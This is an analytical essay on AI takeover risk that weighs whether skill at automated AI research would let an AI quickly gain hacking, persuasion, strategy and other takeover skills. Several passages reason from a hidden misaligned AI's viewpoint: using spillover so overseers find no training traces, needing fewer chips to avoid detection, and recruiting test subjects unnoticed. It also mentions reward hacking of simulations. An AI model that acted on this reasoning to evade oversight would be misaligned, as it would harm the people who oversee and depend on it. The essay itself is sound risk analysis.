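*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing power. An explosion would then require β to be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible,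 partly because a negative β would also allow a fixed team of human researchers to produce an explosion.

One estimate of σ, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, is 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that pay became a smaller share of their research spending. This suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes.

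The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even as computing power has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments brings no extra progress.

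Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. For the version that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming the number of experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

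Their paper makes clear that researchers could settle the question by finding out how much small experiments reveal about large models. Developers already extrapolate from small training runs with some success, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these methods. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so experiments have to be larger to resemble them.

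Even a binding limit on computing power could leave room for a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, uses a formula in which labour and computing power are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Economists can fairly say that such a limit rules out a lasting explosion, but a year of progress at today's pace would still take only about 12 days, which may be fast enough for an AI that needs to advance quickly.

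### Tasks that resist automation

Human researchers could also become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research instantly and for free, so people spend all their time on the remaining 10%. If extra work on some tasks can't make up for too little work on others, research goes at most ten times faster, however good AI becomes at the 90%.

Tadepalli builds a model around this problem. He objects to the usual equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone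 spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above the threshold of 1. The capability estimate relies on time horizons, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Combining METR's data with the spread of task lengths in its tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

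He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement between sources and much of the data is poor. A more informative result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves run from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

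In Tadepalli's model, the upper limit on research also depends heavily on whether tasks can partly substitute for one another. With AI doing 90% of tasks, his baseline assumption of partial substitution puts that limit at about 370 times what people could do alone, compared with ten times if tasks can't substitute at all. But the model leaves out full automation and the computing power needed for experiments, and it gives no special role to an AI that chooses research directions better than any person.

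Davidson, Halperin and colleagues studied the same obstacle in 2026 in a model that includes research on both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks still need people. The share of those tasks has to shrink quickly enough that it never holds back the rest for long. The result shows that such tasks need not prevent an explosion, but we can't tell whether they would in practice, because nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

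### Training runs and the length of a cycle

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not make it finish sooner. In the last row of the table, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months, so from then on software doubles in less time than a company needs to train a new model from scratch. To sustain this pace, each new model would have to deliver several doublings at once, or much of the improvement would have to come from further training of existing models and better tools for them. More efficient training would also help, because a company could reach the same ability with a shorter run. Nobody knows how much improvement these methods can deliver.

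Ord's analysis shows why generation time, the interval between one AI system and its improved successor, matters. In the standard equation, improvement is continuous, so any r above 1 sends capability to infinity at a finite date. Real improvement comes in steps. To reach infinity by a fixed date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many steps, which would have to shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, they all fit into four years. If they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they still get shorter, but their total time grows without limit and capability never becomes infinite.

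Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing. He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate as machines replace people in AI research, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. This could happen well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for instance because of limits in the chips, the basic design of neural networks or the available training data.

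A takeover doesn't require infinite capability, so it is little reassurance that the equations break down before reaching infinity. If each generation took at least a month but doubled the quality of the software, a year could still bring a 4,096-fold improvement. Ord himself notes that AI research could become dangerously fast with just a constant tenfold speed-up.

Ord also concludes that returns measured over a limited period cannot prove or rule out runaway growth, because whether growth runs away depends on the whole course of improvement. An r above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, but he would also look at how r is changing and how much shorter the generations could become.

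### The loop in 2026

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when people still do part of it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Better software directly changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which leads to further improvements. Under their condition, the acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% through both effects combined.

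Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one scale. On their calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers gives about 9% per point since the appearance of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. So acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that changing in the near future.

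The gap between 9% and 15% is rough. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people can be poor judges of that. The 15% depends on how quickly returns diminish, which is also uncertain. Companies could reduce both uncertainties by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list this breakdown among the data they would like to see.

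They also distinguish between getting better at finding software improvements, which is all the loop requires, and getting better at the broad range of tasks that determine AI's effects on the wider world. This matters a great deal for the collapse claim, because AI could become very good at finding software improvements without improving much at those other tasks. AI research would then accelerate while persuasion or strategy lagged behind, and someone who watched only the pace of AI research would overestimate what the AI could do elsewhere.

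### What AI researchers expect

Even AI researchers disagree about how easily automated AI research would speed itself up. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked as scientists at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

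Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, rather than producing them.

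Current staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. The split is weak evidence about who is right, partly because believers tend to leave universities for the companies and an academic who talks about intelligence explosions risks looking like a crank.

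The sample was not random, since ten participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the interviews predate the AI systems of 2026. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave. In 18 of them, researchers said automated AI research would amplify other risks from AI. One called it a "superset worry", because it seems to improve every capability at once. Another said, "It just speeds up other threat models." The first remark is close to the collapse claim, while the second is compatible with keeping the whole list of tasks and expecting each one to come within reach sooner.

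### Weak, moderate and strong loops

How useful a task-by-task breakdown remains to an analyst depends on how fast research eventually becomes. In the invented case from earlier, each missing skill needs 24 months of human research, and the AI has six months before somebody intervenes.

In a weak loop, diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power soon cancel out the gains. If research ends up twice as fast as it is now, each missing skill takes 12 months to develop, and the AI misses the deadline even if it lacks only one. The collapse claim fails in this case, and if a developer shows that a model lacks stealth, that finding will remain true for a while, though the test needs repeating more often than before.

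A moderate feedback loop speeds research up a good deal and then levels off, perhaps because generations can't get any shorter or because people still have to do a few of the tasks. At ten times today's speed, an AI that lacks only stealth could learn it in time, but one that lacks five skills could do so only if it worked on them in parallel. AI research becomes the most important skill on the list, but whether the AI succeeds depends on the others. Testing for those other skills is more informative in this case than in the other two.

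In a strong loop, research keeps getting faster. At a hundred times today's speed, 24 months of research takes about a week, so it hardly matters whether an AI lacks one skill or five. The collapse claim is closest to true here, but only after the loop has run for some time. With the figures Chan and colleagues use, research is only about 1.7 times as fast as today after eight months. Unless full automation brings a large jump at the start, an AI with a six-month deadline gains little from compounding, and tests of its other skills remain informative throughout those six months.

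The evidence fits a moderate loop at least as well as a strong one. Most central estimates of r are only modestly above 1, and shortages of computing power, leftover human tasks and long training runs would each tend to limit the speed of research without preventing it from accelerating. But the uncertainty is too wide to rely on the loop being weak. Even the strongest loop would shorten only the research itself, so the waiting time would remain.

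## How skill at AI research is turned into other skills

An AI could be extremely good at AI research and still be unable to persuade people. Its research skill is a master capability only if the AI can use it to produce the other skills a takeover requires, either in itself or in a system it controls. Human researchers already develop new skills in AI systems, but some skills are much easier to produce than others, in large part because it is quicker and easier to tell whether an attempt has worked.

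### The stages of conversion

To give a system a skill it lacks, a researcher goes through roughly the same stages whatever the skill is.

| Stage | What the researcher does | What comes from outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Define success | Chooses a score that rises only when the system gets better at the real task | For many skills, people's judgement |
| Obtain data or an environment | Collects examples or builds somewhere to practise | Records of experts at work, conversations with people, laboratory measurements |
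| Train | Runs many attempts and adjusts the weights | Chips and electricity |
| Test against reality | Tries the skill outside the practice setting | Live computer networks, real people, physical equipment |
| Repeat | Fixes the faults that the test revealed | Another round of all of these |

Most of the process of turning research skill into hacking skill can happen inside a data centre. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay by someone who works on training models, gives three reasons: there is plenty of free software to practise on, checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one, and AI companies can adapt the isolated environments they have already built for training coding agents.

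Training an AI to persuade is difficult because success is hard to define. A researcher could count an attempt as successful if the person agrees at the end of a conversation, gives money, or still holds the new opinion a month later. Rewarding agreement at the end of a conversation might produce a model that flatters people, while rewarding opinions that last a month makes each round of training take at least a month.

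Training can also stall at the start, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each practice task. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the model will succeed at least once on about 96% of the tasks. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it will succeed on only about one task in 1,600 and learn almost nothing from the rest. Researchers usually deal with this by showing the model worked examples first or by starting with easier tasks. An AI trying to develop superhuman skill at persuasion would have no superhuman examples to copy, so it would have to find a series of easier tasks that build up to it.

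The essay claims that the main bottleneck is now building environments and collecting good starting examples, rather than computing power or model size. It also reports that even small models can reach levels of performance that previously required the best models with over a trillion weights. If that is right, turning AI research skill into skills with clear feedback may take few resources, since building environments is what a skilled AI researcher does. An AI working in secret would then need fewer chips, which would make it harder to catch.

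### Deliberate conversion and spillover

Deliberate conversion is when someone sets out to produce a particular skill and works through the stages above, whereas spillover is when a skill improves as a side effect of training for something else.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a case in which skill at AI research was deliberately turned into skill at hacking. GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model that OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text, up from its predecessor's 67.4%. People chose the goal, but AI did some of the research, since OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to debug its training.

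The same model improved unevenly on other tests. Its success rate at operating an ordinary desktop computer rose from 38.2% to 64.7%, while its score on a demanding software engineering test barely changed, from 56.4% to 56.8%. On a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, it only matched the company's earlier general model. The tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement, but one would expect more even gains if a single ability had improved and raised all the others.

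Deliberate conversion leaves traces that overseers can look for, such as practice environments and training runs, but spillover happens during the company's ordinary work, so there is nothing unusual to find. A misaligned AI could therefore gain a dangerous skill through spillover without taking any risk, though it couldn't choose which skill it got or when.

Developers also want to know whether they can hold one skill back while improving the rest. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with selectively reducing the model's hacking ability. Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, but it is also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attempt worked.

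### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at breaking into software. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, this is a clear case of spillover into hacking, one of Bostrom's six tasks.

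*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* proposes the opposite explanation, that Anthropic had seriously trained a model on cyberattacks for the first time. Its main evidence is that gains were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, whereas pretraining a larger model usually brings broad but modest gains. The author had no inside information, and apparently didn't know that Carlini and colleagues had addressed the question four days earlier.

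Anthropic's statement deserves more weight, because its staff know what they trained the model to do. But outsiders can't check it, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on very similar work. A model that learns to find and fix bugs, run programs and keep trying until a test passes has learned much of what hacking requires. Both explanations also start from strong coding skill. So even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, it shows spillover between closely related skills, and persuasion is much further from coding than hacking is.

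Independent analysts agree that the improvement was real, though it was larger in some parts of hacking than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving fast. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines about 15 hacking tests into one scale. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this scale, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

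The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more to find them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A breakdown of takeover skills with a single row for hacking would not show this difference.

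### Experiments on transfer

Companies rarely publish exactly what they trained a model on, so experiments on smaller models give cleaner evidence about whether training in one skill improves others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 14 billion weights only on mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, its score depended only on whether its final answer was right.

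| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

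Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, including programming, which the model had not practised. Imitation brought similar gains in mathematics but made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they tested more than 20 existing models. They also found that, in the models they had trained, reinforcement learning disturbed the internal representations less than imitation did.

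The headline result may overstate how far the skill transferred. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They report 79.6% for reasoning tasks outside mathematics, but most of that comes from the planning test, where the model started at only 10.7. Without that test, the published scores give about 15%. The planning gain may also have little to do with planning, because models fresh from pretraining often fail to answer in the required format, and either kind of training can correct that.

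The remaining gains were about 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but less than three in medicine and less than one in following instructions. The spillover seems to weaken as tasks become less like mathematics. The experiment used one fairly small model, and none of the tests involved influencing a person or carrying out a plan over weeks, so it provides little evidence about the skills least like mathematics.

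It also shows a drawback that takeover arguments tend to leave out. An AI that trained itself to imitate good persuaders might become worse at something else it needed to do. After adding each skill, it would have to test its old ones and repair any damage before adding another.

### Whether one ability lies behind many

If a single underlying ability determined how well a model did at everything, an AI researcher could raise that ability and gain the other skills without working on them separately. Analysts look for such an ability by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on others.

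AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated the correlations between models' rankings on different tests and found a median of 0.73, where 1 would mean that models rank in the same order on both tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the skills tested are unrelated, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that comparisons of models with a wide range of release dates will tend to show high correlations for this reason.

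Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, in which every test counts positively, accounts for about half the variation. Another, which accounts for much less, distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

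The article describes two worlds that would produce this result. In the "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves every skill. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Heavy spending on specialised training environments also points to the contingent world, though companies might spend the money even if training in one skill greatly improved others.

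Other analyses haven't settled how many abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier studies found one, two or three, largely because they used different models and too narrow a range of tests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that tests are more closely related than current reporting practice implies. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to having many of them. A model could be good at everything because its developer trained each skill separately.

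AI research could still be a master capability in the contingent world, because an AI could use it to develop each of the other skills deliberately, though each would take separate effort, as with Hanson's separate skills. In the deep world, improving AI raises all the skills together, even for a company with no automated researchers. Strong correlations between scores are therefore better evidence that dangerous skills will arrive together than that AI research ability can produce them. The tests in these analyses mostly cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, so they can't show whether persuasion or strategy would improve as well.

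### Skills that lag behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons on nine existing tests. Using data up to early 2025, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and software, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

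A model can be far ahead in one skill while another is still at an early stage, even if both are improving quickly. A two-year lag would matter a lot to an AI with only months to act, but lags can also close fast. On one current test of operating a computer, GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 64.7% in February 2026, not far below the human score of about 72%. This suggests that the obstacle in that domain was one that developers could overcome with data, tools and training.

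METR's sample favours skills that are easy to train, because tests are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning. These tests mostly leave out the skills required for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

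### Five kinds of skill compared

The table gives rough judgements of how much waiting each kind of skill involves.

| Skill | How soon a result arrives | How clear the result is | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Seconds to hours | Very clear on a private copy of the software | Live networks whose defenders react |
| Persuasion | Minutes to weeks | Noisy, because people differ | Building trust |
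| Strategy | Often months or years | Unclear, because luck and opponents matter | Waiting for events |
| Biology and engineering | Days to years | Varies, and each result may be expensive | Experiments, materials, construction |
| Earning money | Seconds to months | A clear total with an unclear cause | Finding customers, building a business |

**Hacking** is the skill that AI research ability converts into most readily. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models making their own attempts and learning from fast, reliable checks, and that models can learn hacking in much the same way. When Anthropic's researchers used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox and an automatic tool to check them, all 112 reports they sent were correct. Real targets are harder because their owners may notice an intrusion and change their defences, but an AI can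 do most of its practice without touching one, so it spends very little time waiting for results.

**Persuasion** is slower to measure, although AI is already good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), bears more directly on where this skill comes from. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and it mattered more than making models larger or tailoring messages to individuals. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

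That is good evidence that deliberate conversion works for short political conversations, but it takes many test participants. Suppose answers on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. A researcher then needs about 9,800 people for each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 390 people for each version. A company with millions of users can run such a test in days, but an AI in hiding would have to find the participants without attracting attention.

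A takeover may also depend on kinds of persuasion that these experiments don't measure. Winning a donation from a stranger takes one conversation, whereas getting an official to break the rules repeatedly may take months of building trust. An AI can hold many conversations at once, but that doesn't make any one relationship develop faster.

**Strategy** gives the least usable feedback. A plan that takes a year gives only one result in that time, and it may fail through bad luck or succeed because the opponent was careless. A program can play millions of games without that delay, but skill at a game may not carry over to other tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could not do anything else. An AI could practise forecasting on past events, if it had not already learned the outcomes, or rehearse plans against copies of itself. The copies would share its mistaken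 beliefs about people, so a plan could work in every rehearsal and still fail when a person did something unexpected.

For that reason, strategic skill may have to come largely from spillover. A model that reasons better and knows more history will probably plan better too, though it is hard to tell how much better. The AI would also find this hard to judge, so it might overestimate its strategic ability and act too early.

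Biology and engineering need physical work. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. They also say that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. Knowledge is less of a barrier. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

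In the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 5.2% of the novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, far too few to show a difference in either direction. The trial measured how much AI helped novices, not an AI's own skill at biology. It is relevant here mainly because an AI without robots would need people to do the physical work. The result is some evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into competent technicians, though newer models may be better at teaching them.

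**Earning money** is unusually easy to measure, but the amount earned doesn't show what caused it. A trader can make money for a month through luck, and a business can lose money for a year before it succeeds. Freelance programming is one of the easier ways to start, because the client can often run a test to check the work. GPT‑5.3‑Codex completed 81.4% of a set of real freelance programming jobs. An AI that can do paid work on a computer may therefore be able to earn something without first converting its research skill into another skill. Earning enough to buy influence over a country would be a different project, because it would depend on customers and competitors who respond at their own pace.

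### Whether simulation can replace waiting

The usual reply is that a sufficiently good AI researcher would find ways to wait less. It could build accurate simulations of people, cells or machines and practise on those. It could also design a system that learns more from each real trial, which researchers call sample-efficient learning.

Waiting time is roughly the number of rounds of real-world testing multiplied by the length of each round, so running fewer rounds shortens the wait even if each round takes as long as before. In the earlier invented case, a skill needs 2.4 months of accelerated research plus 12 months of waiting, and the AI has six months. Suppose the waiting consists of 12 tests that each take a month. If simulation rules out most of the bad ideas and leaves only three real tests, the total falls to 5.4 months, which is within the AI's six months.

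AlphaFold shows that skill at AI research can be turned into skill in biology, since its predictions often spare scientists a long experiment to determine a protein's structure. But it learned from a large public collection of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. There is no comparable collection of data on how officials respond to months of manipulation, or on which plans for seizing power work. An AI would have to gather some of that information itself, which would take time.

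A system trained in a simulation can also learn to exploit the simulation's errors, a form of reward hacking. If it practises on simulated people, it may learn to persuade only them, and the researcher needs real people to find out whether that has happened. Even when the system doesn't deliberately exploit them, practice settings tend to be too easy. METR expects its tests to be easier for AI than real work in the same domains.

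Simulation is most useful when the thing being simulated is software, as in hacking, because an exact copy behaves like the original. It should also help in engineering where the physics is well understood, though prototypes would still be needed to find what the calculations missed. It is least reliable for strategy and long-term persuasion, where the main uncertainty is how particular people will behave.

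Spillover could also avoid the wait. If training on mathematics and code also improved strategy and persuasion, an AI could gain those skills through practice that takes seconds to score. The mathematics experiment supports this only modestly, since the gains were already small on tests of medicine and following instructions. A more informative experiment would train a much larger model only on tasks that a computer can check, then measure how well it persuades people and how its plans turn out.

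## Fast general learning as another candidate

A system might gain every skill a takeover needs without doing any AI research, if it could learn each one from a little experience. This version of the collapse claim makes fast general learning the master capability. It needs the same premises about conversion, deadlines and resources as the version based on AI research, but it doesn't need compounding, because the system could learn these skills without getting any faster at learning.

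### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet gave this ability its best-known definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the tasks' generalisation difficulty. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it meets a task, and experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the task differs from anything that knowledge and practice prepared it for. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

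On this view, skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It was extremely skilled but adapted badly. A fast learner with little skill is more worrying for anyone who relies on a takeover decomposition, because it could fail every test of persuasion today and pass them all after a month of practice.

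Chollet didn't claim that this was the only valid definition, and the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficient learning. His point that human learning has a limited range matters more here. People can learn the piano and algebra, which evolution never prepared them for. But while they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always picks the farthest point. Fast learning is therefore a master capability only if its range includes persuasion, strategy and whatever else a takeover requires.

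### Learning to negotiate by two routes

| | Fast learner | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How it gains a skill | Tries the task and adjusts | Designs practice and a score, then trains a model |
| What it needs | Contact with the task | Chips, training software, access to weights |
| Who ends up with the skill | The same system | The same system or a successor |
| Typical failure | Too few chances to practise | Practice that differs from reality |
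| What overseers could notice | Early mistakes in public | Unexplained training runs |

Suppose a company buys supplies using an AI that negotiates badly but learns fast. At first it offers too little, and several suppliers break off talks. It works out that it should ask about a supplier's costs before naming a price, tries this on the next supplier and keeps what works. If it needs 40 negotiations to match a professional, and each takes a week, one copy working alone needs 40 weeks. Ten copies that negotiate at once and pool their lessons every week need four weeks, or somewhat longer because copies working in the same week can't learn from each other.

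An AI researcher would first choose a score. Rewarding only low prices might produce a model that bluffs and loses suppliers' trust, so the score also counts whether suppliers come back. The researcher builds simulated suppliers from records of past deals and trains a model on 100,000 simulated negotiations, which takes three days. Then it spends a week testing the model on 30 real suppliers. Unlike the simulated suppliers, the real ones don't believe every claim about a rival offer, so the researcher corrects the simulation and repeats the process twice. The three rounds take about a month in total.

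With these invented numbers, the routes take about the same time, but they suit different situations. An AI with a job and no access to its own weights can only take the learning route. An AI with plenty of chips and little contact with people would do better as a researcher, if its simulation is good. Both AIs still need real suppliers, who respond at their own pace.

### Learning unfamiliar games

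The most direct evidence on fast learning comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's test, a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid language and cultural symbols and rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and gravity pulls things down.

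The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which roughly measures experience in Chollet's sense. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human player took by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1%, so an AI that relies on blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

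When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had designed for it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With those features and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

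The foundation says people can solve every game, but it requires only that at least two of about ten testers finish each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Astra's two scores differ because they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

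| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Much of what looked like slow learning was due to this forgetting, and fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

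The 62.7% figure is the right measure of progress since March, because 99.9% also reflects a change of harness. The higher figure is more relevant to takeover risk, since an AI would use the best memory it could get. The foundation had good reason to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard originally, since one that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection, because it manages memory and doesn't supply strategies for the games.

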